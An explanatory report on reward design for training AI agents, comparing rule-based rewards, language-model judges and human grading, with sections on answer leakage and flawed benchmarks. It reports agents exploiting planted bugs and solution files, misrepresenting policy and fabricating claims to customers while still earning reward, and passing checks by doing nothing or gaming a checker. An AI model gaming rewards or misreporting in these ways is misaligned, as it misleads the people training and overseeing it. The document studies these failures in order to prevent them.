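# Deterministic rewards, language-model judges and answer leakage in the training of AI agents

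## How an agent is trained on rewards, and who may know the answer

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring the result and making higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers call the system an agent when it is a language model that works through a task over several steps, calling tools, reading files or asking people questions. The agent's policy is its current way of choosing actions. An episode is one complete attempt, from the first prompt to the final submission. The environment is everything the agent interacts with during an episode, including tools, databases and simulated people. The evaluator assigns the score, which is called the reward.

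The reward is the only signal that guides this kind of training, so if the evaluator rewards the wrong behavior, the agent learns it. Training can also go wrong because most evaluators need the correct answer to mark an attempt. If that answer reaches the agent before it submits, the training rewards the agent for having obtained it.

### One training step

In each training step, the trainer gives the agent the same task several times, and the evaluator scores each episode. The trainer then compares each score with the others in the group and adjusts the model's weights accordingly. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) lists these four stages as sampling, scoring, group normalization and update. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives the example of a model that attempts one maths problem eight times. The model learns from the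 attempts only if some succeed and others fail, because it needs both successes to imitate and failures to move away from.

The usual formula comes from a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The Chinese company DeepSeek used it for its reasoning model, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) states it as follows:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

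Here rᵢ is the reward of episode i, and Aᵢ is its group-relative advantage. Training makes the actions in an episode more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the change is larger when the advantage is further from zero. Suppose a group has eight episodes, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. If two succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If only one succeeds, it gets +2.65 and the failures get −0.38 each. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero. Such groups are common. On a collection of 215,608 maths problems with known solve rates, Bay and Yearick put their share at 44% for groups of eight.

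In agent training, as *TRACE* (2026) describes it, all episodes in a group start from the same environment state, so they differ only through randomness in the model's output. The reward is for the whole episode, so every action in it receives the same advantage. If an agent asks ten sensible questions and an eleventh that happens to extract the answer, the training reinforces all eleven equally.

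Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that the division biases training by difficulty, and a variant called Dr. GRPO drops it. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains the complaint with a group that splits 7–1. Its standard deviation is tiny, so the division inflates the advantages, and nearly decided tasks influence training more than contested ones. The arithmetic supports only part of this explanation. The odd one out in a 7–1 group does get an advantage of 2.65 in magnitude, against 1.00 for any episode in an even group. But Bay and Yearick prove that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the update from the whole group scales with the standard deviation, which is 0.33 for a 7–1 split and 0.50 for an even one. Without the division, it scales with the square, 0.11 against 0.25. The division therefore gives lopsided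 tasks more relative weight, but still less than evenly split ones. This matters for leakage because a lone success on a hard task gets the largest advantage the formula can give in a group of that size, however the agent achieved it.

### Rules, judges and people

Three kinds of evaluator can supply the reward. The simplest is a rule, which is fixed code that produces a deterministic reward. *DeepSeek-R1* used rules that compare the final answer to a maths problem with the known one, or run a submitted program against test cases. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score another model's output, usually against a written list of criteria. *Reward design for RL, grounded in a structured-extraction task* (2026), a practitioner's tutorial, distinguishes judges that grade one attempt at a time from judges that rank several attempts at the same task. Ranking judges suit group-relative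 training well because it uses only the comparison between attempts.

The third evaluator is a person, who grades an episode or picks the better of two. People cannot keep up with the number of attempts made in training. DeepSeek's first reasoning model, for example, made 512 attempts per training step over 10,400 steps, more than five million in all. Developers therefore tend to use human verdicts to train or check an automatic scorer, which then grades the attempts.

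Most large training runs mix the three. DeepSeek did not use neural reward models (networks trained to predict a preference score) for reasoning tasks, because it had seen models learn to exploit them during training. It used them for general helpfulness, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its second reinforcement-learning stage. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer recipe from Amazon that runs its maths and coding stages first and its preference stage last. The recipe orders its stages by how easily an agent could game each reward rather than by reward type, and its instruction-following stage uses an LLM judge quite early.

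### Repeatable, rule-based and correct

Arguments for deterministic rewards often conflate three properties of an evaluator. An evaluator is repeatable if the same episode always gets the same score, rule-based if fixed code computes the score, and correct if the score matches what the agent achieved. Ordinary code that runs on recorded data is normally repeatable, but it isn't necessarily correct.

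In the practitioner's tutorial, an agent must extract facts from military press releases about Afghanistan. The answer key spells the province Paktia as "paktya" in 197 of 4,822 records, so a plain string comparison gives the agent no credit there for writing the usual spelling. This will happen on every run until somebody looks at the data and adds a table of aliases.

LLM judges have a reputation for giving the same answer different scores, and developers often try to fix this by setting the temperature to 0. Temperature controls how much randomness enters a model's choice of words, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely one. Scores can still vary at this setting. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) reports that vLLM, a program for running language models, produced different outputs for the same input when the number of inputs in a batch changed, so the study kept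 the batch size fixed. Even if fixing the batch size makes a judge's scores perfectly repeatable, a judge that could be fooled by confident prose still can be, and it will then give the same wrong score each time.

In one case study in *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026), two leading LLM judges gave an agent's plausible answer 0.85 or more. The log of the agent's actions showed that it had never opened the document on which the answer depended, and Flynt's rule-based score was 0.000. Flynt guarantees that scoring the same log under the same configuration gives the same result, but the zero is correct only if the list of required evidence is correct, and a person has to review that list beforehand.

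### The outage and the engineer

The rest of this report uses the example of an online shop whose payment service has stopped because a security certificate expired. The agent has to find the cause by questioning a second language model that simulates an engineer. The second model's instructions contain the whole incident record, including the cause. After asking its questions, the agent submits one cause, and an evaluator checks it against the target answer, "expired certificate".

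| | May see | May pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The alert and the engineer's replies | Questions, then one submitted cause |
| Simulated engineer | The agent's questions and the incident record, including the cause | Observations the agent asks about, such as when the errors began; never the cause, and no confirmation of a guess |
| Evaluator | The submission and the target answer; also the transcript, if it scores conduct | One number, to the trainer, after the episode |

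The engineer is what researchers call an oracle, a part of the environment that holds hidden facts and answers questions. *Conversational Task Disambiguation over Tabular Data* (Ghoroghchian, Scoccola and colleagues, 2026) presents a suite of over 8,000 tasks with similar roles. The agent receives a vague request for data and asks clarifying questions, then a solver model writes a database query. Each task record separates the public request, the clarifications that the oracle may give, and a private reference query for the evaluator. The paper treats the evaluator as trusted, because it only executes queries, and an oracle that runs on a language model as untrusted.

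Their measure of oracle leakage is the agent's success rate with the actual oracle minus its success rate with a perfect one that discloses only what it should. In the outage example, the perfect oracle has to be an engineer who reports observations and leaves the diagnosis to the agent, even though a real engineer who knew the cause would say so. The designer has to write down this definition before anyone can call a reply a leak.

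The table also gives the engineer more information than it strictly needs. Ghoroghchian and colleagues tested the effect of such extra information by letting the model that writes the oracle's replies read the reference query as well. With questions that covered every ambiguity, the extra success due to over-disclosure rose by up to 10.4 percentage points on three of the five datasets and did not detectably change on one. On this evidence, an oracle that has the answer reveals it more often than one that doesn't, though it does not reveal it every time.

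### What the evaluator's errors cost

A false positive is a reward for a failed attempt, as when the agent submits "a certificate, network or database problem" and a lenient judge accepts it. A false negative is a reward withheld from a successful attempt, as when the agent submits "TLS credential past its validity date" and a string comparison rejects it.

Let q be the share of attempts that truly succeed, FN the share of successes that the evaluator rejects, and FP the share of failures that it rewards. Then

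expected reward = q(1 − FN) + (1 − q)FP = FP + q(1 − FN − FP)

With a false-negative rate (FN) of 10% and a false-positive rate (FP) of 5%, a right attempt earns 0.90 on average and a wrong one 0.05. The difference is 1 − FN − FP, or 0.85. The average reward is FP + (1 − FN − FP) × the success rate, so an agent that succeeds a fifth of the time averages 0.22. The agent learns from the difference between right and wrong attempts. The constant FP term has no effect on training, because the advantage formula subtracts the group mean, which cancels anything that every attempt receives. With half the attempts succeeding and a large group, these error rates shrink the expected difference in advantage between a right and a wrong attempt from 2.0 to about 1.7.

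Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive the same relation in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. Rad and colleagues identify the gap as Youden's index, an old statistic for the quality of a test. In their analysis, training improves the agent when the index is above zero, and errors mostly slow the improvement down. The agent drifts when the index is zero and gets worse when it is negative. They trained a small model on Python tasks with artificial errors in the reward, and its accuracy went from rising to falling at about the predicted point.

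The 0.85 figure, though far from zero, is reassuring only if error rates stay the same from one attempt to the next, and Cai and colleagues say that real errors can depend on content. They cite findings that LLM judges accepted 35% to 67% of wrong answers that opened with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step. If such openings earn reward, an agent in training produces more of them, and the average error rate measured before training no longer applies to its attempts.

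This accounting misses leaked answers. Suppose the simulated engineer mentions the word "certificate" and the agent submits it. The rule finds that the two strings match and gives the reward. The comparison is accurate, but the reward is a false positive relative to the task's purpose, which was diagnosis. An audit of the rule alone would never find this error. Flynt uses the term "state-invalid correct" for any true answer that the agent could not validly have reached from the evidence it was entitled to use.

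### When an answer can leak

Answer leakage is information about the target answer that reaches the agent by an unintended route. The engineer's proper replies also carry information about the answer, but they are not leakage, because the agent's task is to narrow down the cause from them.

It follows that knowing the answer is not enough to leak it. A judge that reads the target answer and returns a single number after the episode cannot tell the agent anything within that episode, because the agent has already submitted. The number does change the weights, and so affects later episodes, but that is just training. (If the same outage comes round often enough, the agent may learn to say "expired certificate" on sight. The cure for that is fresh incidents.)

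An answer can leak only if it has some way to reach the agent. The judge might write comments that the agent reads before its next try, the engineer might give a hint, or a file with the target answer might be in a directory that the agent can open. A less obvious route is a teacher model that has privileged information, such as a reference solution, and corrects the agent's output word by word. Those corrections come after the episode, as the judge's number does, but they contain far more information than a single number and can reveal the answer.

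Some channels carry very little information. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) let a model attempt a maths problem repeatedly and returned the same message after each wrong answer, while the reward went separately to the trainer. The message still reveals that the last answer was wrong. This helps little on an open maths problem, but an agent with five tries at an outage with five plausible causes is certain to find the right one by elimination. Liu and colleagues give smaller rewards for later successes, which discourages elimination but does not prevent it.

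Two other problems are also called leakage. The first, often called data leakage or contamination, occurs when the training set contains test data, so the model has already seen the questions its developers later use to evaluate it. Chang and colleagues removed 4,187 contaminated or suspect samples while assembling a training set of about nine million. The second is preference leakage, a term from *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) for a judge's bias towards models trained on data generated by the judge itself or by a related model. Two models are related if one is derived from the other or if both belong to the same family.

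In that case, the bias can arise without any target answer leaking, because a shared style or format is enough. Li and colleagues trained student models on data from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3, then used the same three models as judges. For each pair of judges, they measured how far each judge's win rate for its own student exceeded the average win rate the two judges gave that student, as a percentage of that average. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the excess averaged 24% with one student model and 28% with another. For GPT-4o and Llama it was close to zero, so a judge related to a student is likely, but not certain, to show the bias.

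## How deterministic rewards score what an agent did

A deterministic reward compares a record of the episode with something the builder specified beforehand. The main designs differ in what they record, and therefore in which mistakes don't reduce the agent's reward.

| Design | Taken from the episode | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer matching | The final answer | A stored answer | Match or no match |
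| Unit tests | A program the agent wrote | Expected outputs for chosen inputs | Pass or fail, or the share of tests passed |
| State comparison | The database or system at the end | The required final state | Identical or not |
| Evidence check | The answer and the log of searches and documents opened | The right answer and lists of required and permitted documents | A score from 0 to 1 |
| Solver check | Each action | The actions that a solving program prefers | +1, 0 or −1 per action |

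### Answers and tests

Answer matching works only if the agent puts its answer where code can find it. For maths problems, *DeepSeek-R1* required the final answer in a set format, such as inside a box. It also gave a separate reward for wrapping the reasoning in designated tags. This format reward had the same weight as the reward for a correct answer, so a well-formatted wrong answer still earned some reward. Once every attempt in a group has the format right, the format reward cancels out of the advantage.

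The comparison can be loose or strict. The first example in Prime Intellect's *Environments*, a guide to the company's software for building training environments, gives a reward of 1 if the stored answer appears anywhere in the response. That rule accepts "14" when the answer is "4". The guide also describes a stricter checker, which extracts the boxed answer and tests whether it is mathematically equivalent to the stored one.

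Two correct programs can look nothing alike, so for code the evaluator compares behaviour. It runs the agent's program on inputs chosen in advance and checks the outputs, so the reward is only as good as the choice of inputs. Builders can test a whole system the same way. AppWorld is a set of 750 tasks in which agents write programs to operate nine apps. According to *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), its tests check whether the agent completed the task and whether it changed anything it shouldn't have.

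### Final states

The standard case of state comparison is *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a set of customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. The agent talks to a customer, whom a second language model simulates, and changes records through software tools. The reward multiplies two checks:

reward = (final database matches the required one) × (replies contain the required information)

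Each check gives 1 or 0, so the agent must pass both. In one task, the customer Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent earns the reward if the only change to the database is the return of the bottle and its messages contain "54.04" and "41.64". The reward doesn't depend on what else the agent looks up or how it words its replies.

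This works only if the task has exactly one right outcome. If the instructions didn't specify a payment method, for example, the simulated customer might name a different one each time, and a correct agent would sometimes fail. Yao and colleagues therefore wrote each instruction, ran an agent on it, read the transcript and revised the wording until they saw no ambiguity. They also ran each shop task more than 40 times and checked those with low success rates. Because they resolved ambiguities while writing the tasks, nobody has to interpret the conversation during scoring.

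A reward of 1 may be necessary for success but not sufficient. If a shop's policy requires the agent to get explicit confirmation before a return, an agent that skips this step still leaves the database in the same state as one that follows the policy. Both receive the same reward when it depends only on the final database.

Benchmark builders still use this design. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes a successor, τ²-bench, which adds telecoms support tasks in which the customer can also operate tools. *When Interfaces Speak* introduces a benchmark of 1,000 tasks in ten domains and scores them by whether the final database exactly matches the expected one.

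A reward that checks only the final state can miss false statements an agent makes along the way. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (Arora, Nigam et al., 2026) describes a training environment at Uber that simulates a customer-support desk, where an agent issues refunds, orders replacements and locks accounts. The outcome reward compares the final state with a curated answer. It ignores the order of actions but counts duplicates, so a second refund fails. An agent could issue the correct refund, misdescribe the refund policy to the customer and still earn the full reward. With this reward alone, the agent misrepresented constraints in about 40% of the episodes that earned a positive reward, and it fabricated claims in about 3.8% of episodes.

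Arora and colleagues responded by adding more rules. One rejects records that contain forbidden values. Another compares the number of records at the start and end, which catches an agent that creates spurious ones. A third compares factual claims in the agent's reply with what its tools returned. An efficiency score penalises invalid calls, repeated calls and unnecessary steps. The paper doesn't report how much misrepresentation remained. It leaves the coherence of replies and the quality of reasoning to LLM judges.

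### The evidence behind an answer

GroundEval, Flynt's framework, scores how the agent reached its answer as well as the answer itself. Its inputs are the agent's structured answer, a log of its tool calls and a contract, which is a file stating what the agent had to check and what it was allowed to see. The software drafts the contract from one recorded run, and a person corrects it. The draft omits any requirement that didn't come up in that run, so the reviewer has to notice what is missing.

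The framework asks three kinds of question about a company's records. Perspective questions ask whether a particular employee could have known something on a particular date. Counterfactual questions ask whether one event would have happened without another. Silence questions ask whether something failed to happen, and a correct "no" is not enough unless the agent looked in the places where the evidence would have been. Each response gets an answer score and a trajectory score (for the route), which combine as

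S = (wₐ × answer + wₜ × trajectory) × (1 − v)²

Here v is the violation rate, which counts calls that reached documents that employee was not allowed to see or documents from after the date in question. If v is 50%, the score falls to a quarter. The answer weight wₐ is 0.4 for Perspective, 0.5 for Counterfactual and 0.3 for Silence, and the trajectory weight wₜ is 1 − wₐ.

In Flynt's comparison of GroundEval with LLM judges, the agent never opened a wiki page and answered a Silence question by denying that the page existed. Kimi-K2.6 scored the response 0.90 and ChatGPT-5.5 scored it 0.85. GroundEval gave the answer 0.000, but it gave the trajectory 0.273 because the agent had done some relevant searching. The combined score was 0.7 × 0.273, or 0.191.

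The judges were given only the question and the agent's prose, while GroundEval had the log and the right answer. The case therefore shows that a judge without the log can't distinguish a search the agent ran from one it only described. It doesn't show that code scores responses better than a model given the same information. Flynt did not run that comparison and reports judge scores for only this one response.

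The wider results cover 96 questions about a simulated company with 72 people and 22,530 logged events. One model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, averaged 0.350. It also answered the questions with no access to the records at all, and on two of the three kinds it did better that way:

| Answer score | Without records | With records |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.200 | 0.214 |
| Counterfactual | 0.220 | 0.063 |
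| Silence | 0.487 | 0.359 |

Flynt treats a small gap between the columns as a warning that the wording of the questions may give away the answers. A negative gap is odder, and may mean that the searches misled the agent or that guessing from the wording scored higher than an incomplete search. The answer scores on these two kinds of question are therefore weak evidence of skill at using records.

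### Scoring each action

A single reward for a whole episode can't separate its good actions from its bad ones. *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by scoring each move in puzzles that a program can solve. At each step, the program works out which moves are best. The agent gets +1 for one of those moves, 0 for any other legal move and −1 for an illegal one. A small model trained this way solved 80.6% of Sudoku puzzles, compared with 29.0% when it was rewarded only for the final outcome. In Minesweeper the figures were 32.6% and 4.2%. Part of the difference may be because the two methods used different amounts of computing.

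The Minesweeper solver calculates the probabilities from the squares already revealed, as a player would, without using the mines' locations. A reckless move that happens to hit a safe square therefore doesn't get the +1. In the outage example, a similar evaluator would reward the question that best narrows down the causes given what the engineer has said so far, without being given the actual cause. No such solver exists for open conversation. When Yuan and colleagues extended the method to τ²-bench, they used an expert language model to choose the preferred actions, which gave up the solver's guarantee.

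### Facts planted in advance

Some tasks have no stored answer to compare with, and working out what an agent was doing from its transcript requires interpretation. A builder can avoid both problems by planting a fact in the environment before the episode starts and scoring the agent's behaviour against it. Researchers call this approach verifiable by construction. In the simple case of the expired certificate, the evaluator knows the cause only because the builder set the date.

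In *From RLVR to RLSVR*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to summaries and stories. Their method, SpyRL, is based on a party game. Five players summarize the same report, but one of them, the spy, gets a version with 20% of the text masked. The players then read all five summaries and vote on who the spy is. Because the environment chooses the spy at random before the players write, code can check whether each vote is right.

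That makes the voters' reward deterministic. The writers' reward, however, falls as a writer attracts more votes, and the paper's pseudocode labels it "non-verifiable". A model's opinion therefore still determines the writers' score. The planted fact constrains that opinion, because training rewards voters for detecting missing information, and a voter who judged by style alone would often pick the wrong player.

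There is fairly good evidence that this improves the writing. Ten doctoral students compared stories without knowing which model wrote them, and on one set of prompts they preferred SpyRL's to the untrained model's 80% of the time. SpyRL also roughly tied with a model trained on GPT-4o's verdicts, winning 48.9% and 48.2% of comparisons on two writing benchmarks. GPT-4o judged the paper's pairwise tests and may have favoured the model it had helped to train.

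In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) give agents a file system and text games such as Wordle and Tower of Hanoi, and deliberately add ways to cheat. In single-player games, these are a hidden file with the solution and a bug in the rules, such as a Tower of Hanoi that allows a large disk on a smaller one. In two-player games, the agent can find a file with its opponent's instructions, or one that lets it insert text into what the opponent reads. Fixed code checks every action and flags any cheating. Roth and colleagues chose this over human inspection, which doesn't scale, and over LLM judges, which they consider unreliable and expensive.

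Across 12 models, agents used the planted shortcuts in 17.2% of runs on average. They exploited the planted bugs in 34.8% of runs and opened the solution file in 12.7%, with individual models ranging from 0% to 56.3% on the file. Explicitly forbidding such behaviour lowered the rate, but not to zero. For most models and games, the rate also rose as the game got harder. This is a problem for group-relative training, which gives the largest advantage to a lone success on a hard task, because agents also tend to look up the answer most often on hard tasks.

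A flag proves that the agent opened the file, but not why. The main set of prompts gave the rules of the game without saying that other files were off limits, and Roth and colleagues accept that an agent may open one out of curiosity. But they point to models that reasoned openly about cheating, and to models that almost always cheated again after the first time. The method also catches only the use of planted temptations, so an agent that exploits a bug the builder doesn't know about raises no flag.

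### Four attempts at one outage

Suppose the agent in the outage example must now repair the payment service as well as name the cause. It picks the cause from a fixed list, so code can check the answer. The correct cause earns 0.4. A state check adds 0.3 if the service has a valid certificate at the end and another 0.3 if test payments succeed. The agent loses both state rewards if it changes anything outside a permitted list. The last two columns compare this scheme with an all-or-nothing reward, with group-relative advantages in brackets.

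| What the agent did | Cause | Certificate | Payments | Partial credit | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named the expired certificate, renewed it and restarted the service | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 (+1.28) | 1 (+1.73) |
| Did the same but forgot to restart the service | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 (+0.47) | 0 (−0.58) |
| Named the expired certificate and repaired nothing | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 (−0.34) | 0 (−0.58) |
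| Blamed the network and switched off certificate checking, so payments resumed | 0 | 0 | 0, forfeited | 0 (−1.42) | 0 (−0.58) |

The all-or-nothing reward gives an almost complete repair the same failing score as a dangerous workaround. Partial credit scores them differently, and it provides a training signal even when no attempt succeeds completely. The second row shows the drawback. The shop still can't take payments, but the advantage is positive, so training makes that behaviour more likely.

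Neither scheme detects a leak. If the engineer gives away the cause, the agent collects 0.4 and probably the other 0.6 as well, since renewing a certificate is easy once you know it has expired. If the builder added an evidence check that requires the agent to ask for the expiry date before it submits, an agent that had been told the cause could still pass by asking for the date.

Benchmarks for real outage work use similar checks. In *SRE-Marathon* (2026), an agent earns full credit for a fault only if it links the fault to an alert, names exactly the service and component responsible, and restores the system to health. The benchmark eventually reverses each fault itself, so a repair counts only if the agent finished it before then. The benchmark also counts actions outside the affected area and attempts at forbidden ones, such as reading protected secrets. *SREGym* (2026) also checks repairs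 by the state of the system, but it uses an LLM judge for the diagnosis, largely because agents write it in free text, which code can't mark as it would an exact name. The judge is given the true cause and marks the diagnosis against nine yes-or-no questions.

### Whether the case for rules holds up

In January 2025, *DeepSeek-R1* made an influential case for rule-based rewards on reasoning tasks. It described neural reward models as "susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning" and added that retraining them takes substantial computing and complicates the training process. This doesn't by itself show that a prompted LLM judge fails in the same way.

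DeepSeek never strictly required rule-based rewards outside reasoning tasks. A month earlier, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) had described a trained reward model that decided whether free-form answers matched the reference. Later builders still prefer rules where code can check the result, but they have become more willing to use models elsewhere. Prime Intellect recommends judges where deterministic evaluation is impractical, and Uber's environment combines judges with deterministic rewards. SpyRL instead changes the task so that a rule can score at least part of it.

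The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* calls rule-based checks "resistant to manipulation or exploitation", which is about half right. They resist persuasion, because a string comparison gives no credit for confident prose. But an agent can still exploit a gap between the rule and the task, as the 40% figure from Uber and the bug exploits in Roth's games show.

Scoring with rules instead of a judge model saves money, but the saving per attempt can be small. Wang and colleagues paid about $900 to use GPT-4o as a judge over 50 training steps of 1,024 attempts each, which is less than two cents an attempt. Using Qwen3.5-27B as the judge cost about $200. At the GPT-4o rate, judging the five million attempts in DeepSeek's first reasoning run would have cost a little over $90,000. Rules avoid that expense but add work at the start, because someone has to write tasks with one right outcome and test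 them as carefully as Yao and colleagues did. Rules are therefore cheapest when a builder reuses each task many times.

Deterministic scoring gives the same log the same score every time, but an agent rarely produces the same log twice. In 2024, GPT-4o solved about 61% of τ-bench's shop tasks on a single try, while its chance of solving the same task in all eight tries was only about 25%. Flynt proposes using GroundEval to test whether a new version of an agent has got worse. A lower score could be luck, so builders need to run repeated episodes to rule that out.

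Auditability is the strongest of these reasons, and Flynt's own results illustrate it. In one Perspective example, the agent opened meeting transcripts that the employee's role had no right to see, and GroundEval flagged seven violations. The published score after the penalty is 0.230. That equals 0.6 × 0.384, the trajectory part of the score before any penalty, so the figure seems to leave out the (1 − v)² term. Readers can find this apparent omission by redoing the arithmetic, but they can't recompute Kimi's 0.90, and the explanation that came with that score wrongly credited the agent with checking all the wiki activity on that date.

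The last reason concerns leakage. A judge that marks answers against a key is a second model that must be given the key, whereas a rule can hold the key and return only a number. Some of the oracles that Ghoroghchian and colleagues tested are also fixed code, which matches the agent's question to a stored reply and returns it word for word, or refuses if nothing matches. Such an oracle can't generate a new hint, although a stored reply can still reveal too much.

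This protection covers only the part of the environment that the rule replaces. τ-bench has a rule-based reward, but a language model still plays its customer. That does little harm, because the customer, Mei Davis, is supposed to tell the agent what she wants. But the engineer in the outage example is supposed to withhold the cause, and a rule that runs after the episode can't stop the engineer from revealing it. The rule also needs a stored copy of the answer, and some of the agents in Roth's games opened the solution file when they could reach it.

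## Where deterministic rewards give wrong verdicts or expose the answer

The errors a rule makes depend mostly on what it compares. Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and found that answer-matching rules mostly err by rejecting right answers, while tests that run a program mostly err by accepting wrong ones. Both kinds also fail if the stored answer is wrong, covers only part of the task, or is accessible to the agent.

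### Right answers in the wrong form

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used rule-based checkers for mathematics on several models' answers to 1,000 questions from each of four training sets. GPT-4o labelled the answers right or wrong, and its labels agreed closely with human ones on a sample of 1,000. More than 99% of the answers a checker accepted were right, but on average the checkers rejected 14% of right answers. A rule may fail to match "180 minutes" with "3 hours", or 0.5π with 90° in a geometry problem.

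Rule-based checkers reject more correct answers as models improve, because stronger models solve harder questions, whose answers are longer and more varied. The false-negative rate reached 22% on one of the harder maths sets, and one checker rejected 53% of correct answers on a set of general science questions. An agent also gets stronger during training, so a false-negative rate measured at the start may underestimate the rate at the end.

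Deterministic checkers give repeatable verdicts, but those verdicts can also depend heavily on the checker's settings. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, four configurations of common maths checkers marked the same set of rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. One configuration accepted 95.2% of them and another only 53.8%. The audit also found a checker that accepts answers that are off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or more.

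One remedy is to have a language model recheck only the answers that the rule has rejected. Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way. It averaged 57.3 on six maths benchmarks, compared with 55.0 when trained with the rule alone, but training took about 26% longer. *TinyV* (2025) uses a small model for the same job. According to Gupta and Joshi, its audit of about 226,000 rejected responses found that 38.5% were correct, and the main cause of these wrong rejections was ordinary words in the response or the answer key. Rechecking isn't always worth the extra computation. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that a strong model-based checker was very important for answers that are hard to verify, but mattered less for competition problems with numerical answers.

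Rules do worse on web tasks, where an agent has many acceptable ways to finish. For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had experts review 1,302 attempts by four models on five benchmarks. The benchmarks' own rules passed only 55.9% of the attempts that the experts considered successful. In one task from WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of real websites, the agent has to name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The rule accepts only the exact text "Acadia National Park", so it fails an agent that gives the name in a full sentence.

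Success rates on WebArena, in per cent, varied widely with the evaluator:

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o as judge | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1 | 64.1 | 30.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.3 | 50.0 | 25.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3 | 52.6 | 29.5 |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4 | 27.6 | 18.4 |

If the rules had lowered every score by the same proportion, they would at least have ranked the agents correctly. Instead they put Qwen2.5-VL ahead of GPT-4o, while the experts put it nine points behind. (The judge made the same mistake.)

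The rules were more precise, though. When they accepted an attempt, the experts agreed 83.8% of the time, while no LLM judge reached 70%. If a quarter of attempts truly succeed, the measure from the first section, 1 − FN − FP, is about 0.71 for the GPT-4o judge and 0.52 for the rules. This suggests the judge would train an agent better, but only if the agent can't learn to trigger the judge's errors.

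### Wrong answers that pass

Tests accept wrong programs when they check too few cases. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks in which an agent fixes a real bug and the evaluator runs the project's tests. One analysis found that agents had passed 5.2% of the tasks without a correct fix. In another study, a deliberate search found fixes that were known to be wrong but still passed for 28.5% of the sampled tasks. Training also searches for whatever earns reward, so the 5.2% figure may understate the risk once an agent trains on such tests.

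Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found a similar gap in KernelBench, which asks agents to write fast programs for graphics chips. Its tests used random input values but never varied the data's shape or memory layout, so the benchmark overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

A deterministic checker can also test a by-product of a skill instead of the skill itself. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark in which a model must work out a general rule from labelled examples, but the checker tests only whether the model's answer gives the right labels. Models trained with reinforcement learning learned to list the labels one by one. One model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks. In a training run with this checker, the measured reward and the true reward began to diverge after about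 250 steps.

### Passing by doing nothing

Some of the simulated customers in τ-bench ask for things the company's policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the required final database is the same as the starting one. Zhu and colleagues found that these tasks make up 38% of the airline set and 6% of the shop set, and that an agent that sends empty replies passes all of them. On the airline tasks, that agent beat one built on GPT-4o, which solved 35%. An agent that recites the whole database passes a few more tasks, because the required text can appear anywhere in the replies.

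The outage example would have the same weakness if some of its alerts were false alarms, where the agent should change nothing. For those alerts, a state check would give the same reward to an agent that investigated and one that never asked the engineer a question. If other attempts in the group made needless changes, training would reinforce the attempt that didn't investigate.

The developers of τ-bench have repaired many of its tasks, but they have only partly fixed this problem. Victor Barres, one of the developers, dates a release with community-contributed task fixes to 18 March 2026, and *MAD-OPD* (2026) reports more than 75 fixes. According to *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026), most shop tasks now combine the database check with an LLM judge, which decides whether certain written statements about the conversation are true. But only 40 of those 112 tasks have any statements to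 check. The airline tasks still use the original two checks.

As a further safeguard, the evaluator scores an episode only if the agent or the customer ended it, so an agent can't pass by stalling until the time limit (*Agents' Last Doubt*, 2026). An agent that does nothing would probably still pass an airline task that calls for a refusal if the customer gives up and ends the conversation. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) identifies refusal tasks as the ones where scoring by outcome and scoring by behaviour give different verdicts.

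### Wrong answer keys

Princeton University's agent leaderboard lists known faults in 24 of the 50 tasks in *τ-bench (airline, original)*. Its cleaned version, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, keeps the other 26. Some of the faulty answer keys contain the wrong passenger details. Others require the agent to cancel a flight that the policy forbids cancelling, so the agent can pass only by breaking the policy, and training on these tasks would teach it to do so.

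Audits in 2026 found errors in several of the best-known benchmarks. In February OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit did not cover the other problems. OpenAI also estimated that about 30% of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, are broken. In June the research group Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath, its collection of very hard maths problems, which addressed errors in 42% of them.

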